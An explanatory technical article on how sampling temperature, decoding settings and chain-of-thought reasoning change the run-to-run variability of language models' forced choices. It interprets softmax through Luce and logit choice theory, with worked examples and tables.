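# How Sampling Temperature and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Change the Variability of Language Model Decisions

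## How a language model chooses, and what counts as variability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Researchers increasingly use such models as subjects in choice experiments, asking which of two outcomes, products or policies the model prefers. If they ask the same question a hundred times, the model may choose one option 70 times and the other 30. This split depends on how developers trained the model, whether it writes out reasoning before it answers, and a setting called temperature, which the person running the model can change.

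### One choice, from prompt to answer

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical forced choice to test whether the stated preferences of 23 models are coherent. The prompt presents two states of the world as Option A and Option B (receiving a pet parrot, for instance, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property). It asks which the model would prefer and ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

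A tokenizer first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The network then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Neither step is random, since the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions give the same logits, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out. Randomness enters at the decoder, the routine that uses the logits to choose a token.

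The decoder converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If u_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then

p_i(T) = exp(u_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, informally define a language model as just such a collection of next-symbol distributions, one for each string that could come before. After an instruction to answer "A" or "B", most of the probability usually sits on those two tokens, and a little may remain on others (the "I" of "I would prefer", say).

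The odds of choosing A over B depend on the difference between their logits, called the logit gap, and on the temperature T. They equal exp((u_A − u_B)/T). A 70/30 split at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because temperature divides the gap, values below 1 widen it and sharpen the distribution, while values above 1 shrink it and flatten the distribution. Economists call this formula the Luce or logit choice rule, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies it to single-letter answers like these. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) traces the temperature parameter to a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski and gives its typical range today as 0 to 2.

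The decoder then draws an answer by generating a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. If A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, a number below 0.7 gives A and any other number gives B. Because the number comes from a deterministic algorithm, a run with the same starting seed, logits and software reproduces the same answer. Runs count as independent only if each one uses fresh random numbers.

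As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. The formula itself breaks down at T = 0, since it would require division by zero, so most software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. (Deployed systems can still vary at temperature 0, because of how servers process requests.)

Many decoders also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach p, then rescales them in the same way. This can eliminate one option in a binary choice. With top-p at 0.95, if one option has 96% of the probability, only that option is kept and the other is never chosen.

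### Where training and reasoning come in

The logits are a product of training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model does not consistently answer questions; it may follow a question with another question, as many web pages do. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has several stages.

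In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations until it answers like an assistant. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. *MixDPO* (2026) describes the standard assumption in this stage that the probability of an annotator preferring one answer is a logistic function of βΔr, where Δr is the difference in reward between the two answers and β is a constant for how strongly preferences track that difference. Preference training therefore uses a choice rule of the same form as the two-option softmax. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can verify, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable.

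Each of these stages changes the logits, so a post-trained model could choose A 95% of the time at temperature 1 when its base model chose A 70% of the time at the same temperature. Researchers call this concentration of probability "sharpening".

Reasoning adds text, called the reasoning trace, between the question and the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers have since trained models to do this unprompted, largely through reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and many current models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. "Reasoning on" can therefore mean the prompt, the mode or both. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a prompt written for reasoning and also turned on the model's own reasoning setting where one was available.

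Hydari and Iqbal point out that the decoder produces a reasoning trace token by token, like any other text, so two different traces are not evidence that the network explores random paths internally. But each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs of an identical prompt may compute the final logits for "A" and "B" from different texts. A softmax over those two letters then describes only the last step of the choice, and the randomness may have entered hundreds of tokens earlier.

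### Three measures for a repeated prompt

The choice rate is the share of repeated runs in which a model picks a given option. If the model picks option A in k of n independent runs, the estimated choice rate for A is k/n. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) analyses this estimator for binary prompts. A small sample can make a model look more consistent than it is. For example, a model whose true choice rate is 74% gives ten identical answers in ten runs about one time in twenty.

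Agreement probability is the chance that two independent runs make the same choice. If a model picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, both runs pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both pick B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. In a finite sample, the estimate is the share of pairs of runs that agree. Seven A's and three B's form 45 pairs, of which 21 + 3 = 24 agree, or 0.53. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) computes this share from five runs per item and calls it self-consistency. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the same term for a different measure, the share of sampled answers that match the majority answer, which would be 0.70 in this example.

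Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures the spread of a distribution in bits. It is 0 when the model always picks the same option and 1 when it splits evenly between two. The 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the two-option maximum. Unlike the choice rate of a single option, entropy and agreement probability extend directly to choices among three or more options.

Softmax gives all three measures at any temperature for a choice that is 70/30 at temperature 1, provided the model answers at once with a single token:

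| Temperature | Choice rate of A | Agreement probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The logits are identical in every row.

### Different things called inconsistency

Papers use "inconsistent" for at least three findings: a model chooses differently on identical prompts, rewording the question or swapping the options changes its choice, or changing a setting changes its majority choice. The subject here is only the first, called run-to-run variability, but the other two are easy to mistake for it.

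Measuring wording and order effects and run-to-run variability on the same items makes it possible to separate them. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, took two sets of four-option questions, one on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity, and sent each question to a commercial model four times unchanged and once in each of the four rotations of its options. On the cybersecurity set, 9.2% of items received different answers across the unchanged calls and 37.4% across the rotations. Without the unchanged calls, all of the 37.4% might have been mistaken for an effect of option order, or for noise. The model they tested outputs a probability distribution in one step and generates no text, so we can learn little about chat models from these percentages, but the same design can be used to test them.

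*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar contrast for eight language models at temperature 0. When Lee repeated the same prompts, 91.7% to 98.6% of the choices matched. Across five variants of the same value dilemma, all five choices matched in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. This comparison exaggerates the gap because five answers are less likely to match than two. But if run-to-run noise were the only source of variation, a model whose repeated runs match 91.7% of the time would still give five matching answers in 80% to 84% of cases, so most of the gap remains. The results call for caution because this is a one-author working paper, each model wrote its own story for each variant, and the stated interval of three to four weeks between test and retest does not fit the dates given for two of the models. Lee also reads the agreement of at least three of five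 variants in 100% of cases as a sign of stable preferences, but with only two options, at least three of five answers always agree, even if they are random.

A model can give the same answer every time to a fixed prompt and still change its answers considerably when the prompt is reworded. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models survey questions about values, ten times with a fixed prompt and then with 30 rewordings of the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran at deterministic settings, gave the same answer on every repeat of the fixed prompt. Across the rewordings, its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found a similar pattern when models picked genes from a fixed data table. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning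 could each produce highly stable lists, but for some models the two lists barely overlapped.

Pooling answers from both presentation orders can hide the difference between position bias and run-to-run variability. Ajayi and colleagues ran each pair of statements ten times in each order, all at temperature 0, and merged the twenty answers into a single win rate. Mazeika and colleagues also aggregate over both orders. This is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards the first option, but it gives a model that always picks the first option a win rate of 50%, the same as a model that picks at random on every run. Within each order, the agreement probability is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Measuring run-to-run variability therefore requires analysing the two orders separately.

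A change in the majority choice is different from a change in run-to-run variability. Suppose a model picks A in 95% of runs with reasoning off and B in 95% of runs with reasoning on. The typical answer has reversed, but variability is the same because the agreement probability is 0.905 under both settings. In the table above, by contrast, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the runs much less repeatable, while A remains the majority choice throughout.

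### Reading preferences off choices

This matters most to people who infer a model's preferences from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues convert choice frequencies into utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome. They also find that larger models choose more decisively, which they interpret as a step towards complete preferences, meaning that the model has a ranking for any pair of outcomes. But a choice rate of 100% may reflect a strong preference, a low temperature or a distribution that training has sharpened, and the answers alone are not enough to distinguish these causes. Under greedy decoding, a model with 51% of its probability on A and a model with 99.9% on A both choose A every time. Elicitation at temperature 0 is common practice; *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes it as a "deterministic forced-choice setting". It reveals which option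 has the higher logit, but not by how much.

Forcing a choice between two options also removes information. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in addition to the two options. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A model that picks A in every run of a binary prompt might well have given a neutral answer if the prompt had allowed one.

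Raising the temperature also does not create a preference where there was none. *PriceBench* (2026) tested models as booking agents and found five that kept picking the same position on the screen regardless of the offers. At temperature 0.7, four of the five still did. The fifth, a very small model, began to vary its choices, but prices and other attributes explained little of the variation. Repeatable answers are also not necessarily right. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), repeated gradings at temperature 1 agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Agreement between single gradings and human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75.

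A model may pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), existing work treats such cycles as sampling noise around a single ranking. The paper disputes this and argues that differences in prompt and presentation order do not explain the cycles either. Whether it is fair to call the cycles noise depends on how much a model's choices vary when the prompt stays the same, and on how much of that variation comes from the temperature setting.

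## Temperature as the scale of a Luce or logit choice rule

Psychologists and economists have used the softmax formula for decades to describe people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. The same theory applies to a language model that answers with a single token, and it predicts exactly how the choice rate changes with temperature.

### Luce's axiom and its weights

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from one assumption about choice probabilities, which is now known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose a person picks x over y at odds of 7 to 3 when those are the only options. The axiom requires the odds between x and y to stay at 7 to 3 in any larger set that contains both. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) write it as an equation between products:

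P(x from {x, y}) × P(y from S) = P(y from {x, y}) × P(x from S)

where S is any set that contains x and y.

This is enough to give every option a single number. Take any option r as a reference, and let the weight v(x) be the odds of x over r when only those two are available, so that v(r) = 1. In a larger set S that includes r, the axiom makes the probability of x equal to v(x) times the probability of r. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, r has probability 1/Σv(y), and therefore

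P(x from S) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

with the sum running over every option y in S. Economists often call this the strict utility model, as McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes.

The weights form a ratio scale, like mass or length, so only their ratios affect the choice probabilities. Weights of 7 and 3 give the same probabilities as weights of 70 and 30. If a third option with weight 5 is added to the first pair, the probabilities become 47%, 20% and 33%, and the odds between the original two remain 7 to 3.

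Softmax is Luce's rule with the weight of token i set to exp(u_i/T). Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes the general equivalence between Luce's rule and the logit model used in statistics, which requires only this kind of transformation. Multiplying every weight by a constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and corresponds to adding a constant to every logit, so only the gaps between logits affect the choice.

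### Gumbel noise and the softmax formula

Luce's axiom constrains the probabilities but doesn't explain what produces them. In random utility models, they arise because each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the person picks whichever option has the highest total at that moment. McFadden's survey traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 assumed normally distributed noise. The logit version that economists adopted, which goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), instead uses Gumbel noise, which has a skewed distribution with a long right tail.

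For a language model, the noisy score of token i is u_i + T·G_i, where the logit u_i is the fixed part, the temperature T scales the noise, and G_i is a standard Gumbel variable drawn independently for each token. A standard Gumbel variable falls below g with probability exp(−exp(−g)), the distribution function that Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) give in their lecture notes. The softmax formula then follows in three steps.

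1. The score of token j falls below some level s with probability exp(−exp(−(s − u_j)/T)). Two abbreviations simplify this: w_j = exp(u_j/T), which is the token's softmax weight, and z = exp(−s/T). The probability becomes exp(−w_j·z).
2. Suppose token 1 has score s. It wins if every other score falls below s. The noise terms are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and token 1 wins with probability exp(−(w_2 + … + w_n)·z).
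3. Token 1's own score is random too, so the last step averages over it. Expressed in z, which runs from 0 to infinity, that score has density w_1·exp(−w_1·z). Multiplying by the result of step 2 and integrating gives

P(token 1 wins) = ∫ w_1·exp(−(w_1 + … + w_n)·z) dz = w_1 / (w_1 + … + w_n)

which is the softmax probability of token 1 at temperature T. *Conditional Logit Models* takes a different route for more than two options. The largest of several Gumbel-noised scores also has a Gumbel distribution, so all the rivals of token 1 can stand in as a single rival, and the two-option result applies.

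*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* states this equivalence as a formal proposition, with the logits as the systematic part of utility and temperature as the scale of the noise. Sampling one token is therefore literally a logit choice. A decoder can either generate a noise term for every token or compare one random number with the softmax probabilities. Both procedures give identical choice probabilities, so nobody could tell from the choices which one the decoder used.

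The noise on each token has a standard deviation of πT/√6, or about 1.28T, by the variance formula in *The Multinomial Logit Model*. In a choice between two tokens, only the difference between their noise terms matters, and its standard deviation is about 1.81T. At temperature 1, a score gap of 0.85 nats is less than half a standard deviation, so the noise often reverses the order of the two scores. A gap of 5 nats is nearly three standard deviations.

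Other noise distributions can also produce Luce's rule for pairs of options. But *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that only the Gumbel distribution (also called "double exponential", or "Weibull" in McFadden's survey) does so for choices among three options. The same paper shows that independent noise must also be Gumbel under a weaker requirement than Luce's axiom, which is that replacing every option with the same number of identical copies never changes the total share each option receives. For example, people offered three identical cups of tea and three of coffee must choose tea as often as people offered one cup of each.

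### What temperature does to the odds

Because temperature divides the logit gap inside an exponential, it acts on the odds as a power:

odds at T = (odds at 1)^(1/T)

Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. The table shows this for a close choice and a lopsided one, giving the choice rate of A and then the odds.

| Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
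| 0.85 nats | 84.5% (5.4 to 1) | 70% (2.3 to 1) | 60.4% (1.5 to 1) |
| 5 nats | 99.995% (22,000 to 1) | 99.3% (148 to 1) | 92.4% (12 to 1) |

When the gap is 5 nats, temperature has little effect within the usual range. Even at T = 2, the typical maximum, the model picks A in 92% of runs. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 5.9.

The formula can also be reversed, since raising the odds at temperature T to the power T gives the odds at temperature 1. This helps in judging how much to infer from identical answers. If a model picks A in 100 runs out of 100, its rate of choosing A is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. If those runs used T = 0.5, the corresponding lower bound at temperature 1 is only 85%. At T = 0.2 it is 67%, so a model that gives 100 identical answers at that setting could still pick B in a third of its runs at temperature 1.

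Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature does not change their order, so the most likely token is the same at every temperature. In a choice between two single-token labels, temperature therefore changes how often the model picks the less likely label, but not which label is more likely.

### Scale in human and machine choices

Researchers who study people can't observe their utilities or their noise. Suppose one person values A 2 units above B and has noise of scale 1, while another values A 4 units above B and has noise of scale 2. Both pick A 88% of the time, and observing more choices between A and B won't distinguish them. Such choices identify only the ratio of utility to noise, so researchers fix the noise scale by convention. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives*, for example, sets it to 1. Utilities estimated from human choices are therefore always in units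 of noise, and a large estimate may reflect a strong preference or low noise.

With a language model, the experimenter sets T but does not know how many logits one unit of value is worth. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* calls this number κ and writes the logit of an option with value V as κV plus a constant shared by all options in the prompt. Choice probabilities then depend on κ/T.

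One of the paper's prompts shows why κ matters. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% with 20%. The paper values a portfolio at μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. Suppose two models both have β = 1, but κ is 30 for the first and 178 for the second (these values are invented for illustration). With returns written as fractions, both models value A at 0.0375 and B at 0.0656, a difference of 0.0281. At temperature 1, the first model has a logit gap of 0.84 nats and picks B in 70% of runs, while the second has a gap of 5 nats and picks B in 99.3% of runs. The models are equally risk-averse and would rank any set of portfolios in the same order, but the second model's choices are much more repeatable.

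The paper estimates β and κ in two ways. For open-weight models, it reads the logits and regresses the gap between them on the differences in μ and R. The coefficient on μ is κ, and β is minus the coefficient on R divided by κ. For closed models, it has only repeated choices, and a logit regression on them estimates κ/T and −κβ/T. Multiplying the first by the known temperature recovers κ, and temperature cancels in the ratio that gives β. The paper can therefore find κ without logits, provided that T is known and positive and that something fixes the unit of value, here a unit of expected return. Under greedy decoding, κ has no effect on the choices.

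Under this model, running the same menus at several temperatures adds no information about preferences, because temperature rescales every gap between options by the same factor. These runs can only test whether the decoder follows the formula.

The paper uses a value function V in which risk aversion enters linearly, to avoid a problem with a common family of utility functions, for which it cites Apesteguia and Ballester (2018). In that family, the difference in value between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so with additive noise an extremely cautious chooser looks like a random one.

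*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a similar parameter, α, which multiplies the expected utility of each option inside a softmax. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach perfect maximization. Choice probabilities depend on α only through its product with the differences in expected utility, so an estimate of α depends on how the researcher has fixed the utility scale. When a model answers immediately with a single token, α corresponds to κ/T, so doubling the temperature should halve α without changing beliefs or utilities.

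Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a closely related model in game theory. In its usual logit version, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). Each player's expected payoff depends on the other players' probabilities, and in equilibrium every player's probabilities follow this rule given everyone else's. The precision parameter λ runs from 0, where players choose at random, to infinity, where they always play a best response. Researchers estimate λ from how people play, and a low value can reflect carelessness, confusion or a payoff that omits something the players care about. For a language model, λ would again correspond to κ/T, with T known.

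Thurstone's normal noise leads to the probit model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is the normal distribution function evaluated at the utility gap divided by a noise scale. Probit and logit are hard to tell apart for close choices. If both give 70% and the noise is then halved, logit rises to 84.5% and probit to 85.3%. They differ more in the tails. If both give 99.3% and the noise is doubled, logit falls to 92.4% and probit to 89.2%. With human data, a researcher has to decide which noise distribution is more plausible, but decoders use softmax, so the logit figures are exact for single tokens.

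### Red buses, blue buses and new prompts

The standard objection to Luce's axiom concerns similar options. In Rodríguez's example, half of all commuters take the train and half take a red bus, and the operator then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Most people would expect the train to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter. Luce's rule requires the odds between the train and the red bus to stay even, which gives each of the three options a third.

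McFadden's survey credits the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles. It also shows that switching from Gumbel to normal noise is not enough, because any model that uses only each option's average utility and ignores how similar the options are has the same flaw. The noise has to be correlated, so that a commuter who likes the red bus today also likes the blue one. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, developed a practical way to estimate such a probit model because they considered the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

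A language model's decoder never has correlated noise, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds by construction within one prompt. Once the network has computed its logits, deleting a token and rescaling the other tokens' probabilities doesn't change the odds between any two of them.

Adding an option to the prompt is different, because the network computes every logit from the whole menu. Suppose the logits for "train" and "red bus" are equal in a two-option prompt. In a new prompt that also lists a blue bus, the network could give both buses a logit 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) below the train's. The train would then get a half and each bus a quarter, as intuition suggests. The network could also give all three options equal logits, and so a third each, or shift the gap between the train and the red bus in a direction that makes no sense. Softmax allows all of these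 outcomes and requires none of them, so whether IIA holds across prompts is an empirical question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that adding a plainly inferior third asset could shift the odds between the original two.

Temperature affects how visible such a shift is. If a third option widens the gap between A and B from 0 to 0.5 nats, A's share of the A and B answers rises from 50% to 62% at temperature 1, to 73% at temperature 0.5 and to 56% at temperature 2. If the gap instead falls from 5 nats to 4.5, A's share at temperature 1 drops from 99.3% to 98.9%, which few experiments could detect. Comparisons of IIA failures between studies are therefore misleading unless they correct for temperature and the size of the original gap.

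### Where decoding departs from the two-option formula

The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so high temperatures move probability to tokens that are not on the menu. In a crude example, A leads B by 0.85 nats and 100,000 other tokens each sit 20 nats below A. Those other tokens have a combined probability of about 0.01% at temperature 1, 9% at 1.5 and 73% at 2. Real vocabularies are less uniform, but the mechanism is the same, with the small probabilities of a great many tokens adding up. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that at any positive temperature some probability falls outside the menu, unless the experimenter blocks the other tokens.

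Among runs that begin with "A" or "B", the odds still follow the power formula, so discarding the other runs only reduces the sample size. But if the researcher lets the model continue after any other first token and reads an answer from the resulting text, that answer comes from later logits, and the original gap between "A" and "B" no longer determines it.

Truncation causes the opposite problem, because top-k and top-p sampling set some chances to exactly zero, whereas Luce's rule with positive weights gives every option some chance. Economists have studied two-stage rules like this, which select a subset of the options and then apply Luce's rule to it. Truncation doesn't affect the odds between the remaining tokens, but it can make the choice rate jump as temperature changes. Suppose the software applies temperature first and then top-p with p = 0.95. A choice that is 70/30 between A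 and B at temperature 1 follows the formula down to a temperature of about 0.29, where A reaches 95%. Below that, the software drops B and always picks A. With a gap of 5 nats, B never appears until the temperature exceeds about 1.7. An experimenter who left top-p on and saw no variation at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 might wrongly conclude that the gap was enormous.

The power formula can give the wrong probability for an answer whose label has more than one token form. Many tokenizers, for example, have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front. Suppose that at temperature 1 each of these has a probability of 30%, and the single token for "B" has 40%. If the researcher counts both forms as answer A, the model answers A 60% of the time. Applied to that 60%, the power formula predicts 69% at temperature 0.5. The correct figure is 53%, because temperature acts on each token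 separately and each form of A is less likely than B. At temperature 0.25 the model answers A only 39% of the time, and greedy decoding always gives B. Lowering the temperature therefore changes the most likely answer from A to B, even though "B" is the most likely token at every temperature.

This is the red-bus/blue-bus problem within a single prompt. The decoder treats two spellings of one answer as separate options, so together they get a larger share of the probability than one spelling with the same logit would. A researcher should first check which tokens the answer can start with, then compute each token's probability at the chosen temperature and add the results.

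### Whether logits are utilities

Softmax has exactly the same form as the logit choice model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* stresses that the quantity economists must infer from human choices can be read directly from an open-weight model. But this match is weak evidence that a model has preferences, because the same formula applies to every token it generates. After "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Lyon", and no one would conclude that it prefers Paris. Any set of positive probabilities can be converted to logits by taking logarithms and adding a constant, so a single prompt could never contradict the claim that logits are utilities.

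Econometricians face the same problem with data on human choices. McFadden warns that researchers can use, or misuse, the multinomial logit without any theory of choice behind it. The textbook *Introduction to Statistics and Econometrics* adds that a logit model can approximate any model of choice among several options if the researcher is free to adjust the utilities. The formula therefore makes testable predictions only when something restricts how utilities may change from one choice to the next.

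*An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2020) identifies four such restrictions, which together are equivalent to McFadden's model when every option has some chance of being chosen. They are IIA, translation invariance (adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing), presentation independence (relabelling the options changes nothing) and context independence (changing the utility of a third option does not affect the relative probabilities of the other two). An earlier version, *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018), concludes from behavioural evidence that people seem to violate presentation and context independence in typical experiments. Language models that favour whichever option comes first also violate presentation independence. Because people and models may fail the same tests, these failures alone do not make utility less appropriate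 for describing models than for describing people.

A more serious difference is where the noise comes from. In a model of human choice, the noise represents what the researcher cannot observe, such as a passing mood or a feature of an option that the data leave out. McFadden's survey notes that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different tastes. In a language model, the noise comes from a random number generator outside the network and has nothing to do with tastes. Anything like a population would be in the logits. A network trained on text by many writers, 70% of whom would choose A, might give A a probability of 70% because that is the best prediction of the next token. The resulting logit gap of 0.85 nats would reflect how common a view is rather than one agent's mild preference, but a researcher could not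 distinguish the two using a single prompt.

The claim that a logit gap measures a difference in utility is therefore a hypothesis, and it must hold across many prompts as the labels, order and menu of options change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests the axioms behind this hypothesis without assuming that the architecture guarantees them. Across its twelve models, the ranking of the portfolios was fairly stable, but the size of the logit gaps changed with how the prompt presented the portfolios. On this evidence, the sign of a logit gap is a better guide to a model's preferences than its size, although choice rates at any positive temperature depend on both.

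## What changes in theory when the model reasons before it answers

The choice rule so far assumes that one set of logits determines the probability of each choice, but a model that reasons first computes its final logits from text it has already sampled. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, two runs of a customer-support agent are identical until one sampled token differs. One run then looks up the order, while the other escalates the case to a human.

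### The choice as an average over traces

Let x be the prompt, r a reasoning trace and a the final answer. Each run draws a trace with probability p(r|x), and then an answer with probability p(a|x, r). The overall probability of an answer is the average over all traces the model could write:

p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(a|x, r)

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call this the answer marginal. They point out that a single run shows only one trace, so it reveals little about how much support an answer has across other traces.

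Nobody can compute this sum for traces of realistic length. A trace of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the model could write a vast number of other traces. Researchers therefore have to estimate the choice rate after reasoning from repeated runs. With an open-weight model, a researcher can still read the logits for "A" and "B" at the end of a run, but these give p(a|x, r) only for that one trace. That probability can be 99% for A even if the model picks A in only 60% of runs.

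### What the trace decides and what it leaves open

The entropy of the answer across runs splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A|R) + I(A;R)

The conditional entropy H(A|R) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is complete. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines mutual information, here I(A;R), as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, I(A;R) is 0 and all the randomness enters at the final answer. If every trace ends in a firm conclusion, H(A|R) is close to 0 and almost all the randomness in the answer comes from the trace.

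An experimenter can separate the two parts by saving a trace and resampling only the answer that follows it. Repeating this for many traces gives an estimate of H(A|R), and sampling a new trace and answer each time gives an estimate of H(A).

With two options, I(A;R) cannot exceed 1 bit, however much the traces differ. Much of the randomness in a trace concerns wording. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the entropy of each token into three parts: whether a connective such as "wait" or "thus" comes next, which connective it is, and what the substantive continuation would be. In one constructed example, the position with the higher total entropy has 0.08 nats of uncertainty about content, while the position with the lower total has 1.34. They also prove an upper bound on answer entropy in which the choice among connectives can add diversity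 only through its effect on later text. But an even choice between two connectives can add a full bit if the rest of the reasoning depends on it. High token entropy in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how often the answer will change.

### The conditioning argument

A common argument holds that reasoning must make choices less variable because conditioning cannot increase entropy. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, make it for research agents that search the web and open pages. They write an agent's action as a mixture over traces, as above, and then apply a standard theorem:

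H(A|R) ≤ H(A)

From this they conclude that access to a reasoning trace reduces uncertainty about the action. *CogGuide* (2025) uses the same theorem to argue that each stage of its reasoning pipeline narrows the range of possible answers.

The theorem is correct, but both sides of the inequality describe the model with reasoning on. H(A) is the entropy of the reasoned answer across runs. A direct answer, D, comes from an input with no reasoning trace, for which the network computes separate logits, so the theorem does not relate H(D) to either H(A|R) or H(A).

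A model's direct answers might have the same distribution as its answers after reasoning, so that H(D) = H(A). The theorem would then also apply to the direct answer, but reasoning would only move the randomness from the final token to the trace, leaving the choice rate and the agreement probability unchanged.

Suppose a model answers 70/30 without reasoning. With reasoning on, 60% of its traces lead to A with probability 0.99, and the other 40% lead to B with probability 0.99. The choice rate for A is then

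0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

The final token is almost certain in every run, but the choices across runs now split 59.8/40.2, which is closer to even than before. The probability that two runs agree falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

If 95% of traces instead lead to A and 5% to B, and the model still gives the answer its trace leads to with probability 0.99, it picks A in 94.1% of runs, and the probability that two runs agree rises to 0.89.

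| | Choice rate of A | H(A given R) | I(A;R) | Total entropy (bits) | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70% | – | – | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 60% of traces lead to A | 59.8% | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 95% of traces lead to A | 94.1% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The entropy of the answer given the reasoning trace, H(A|R), is the same in both cases with reasoning and far below the entropy of the direct answer. Whether reasoning makes the choice more repeatable depends on how often different traces reach the same conclusion. If 95% of the traces led to B instead, the agreement probability would still be 0.89, but the majority choice would reverse.

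Measurements of certainty given a trace have the same limitation. Zhong and colleagues report that the tokens of an action have higher log probabilities when the model has reasoned first, especially for search queries. This is evidence about the last step, and both reasoning cases in the table would produce it. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracks the model's uncertainty over the answer as it reads more steps of a trace, starting from none. Falling uncertainty shows that the trace narrows the answer, but two traces with opposite conclusions can both reduce uncertainty.

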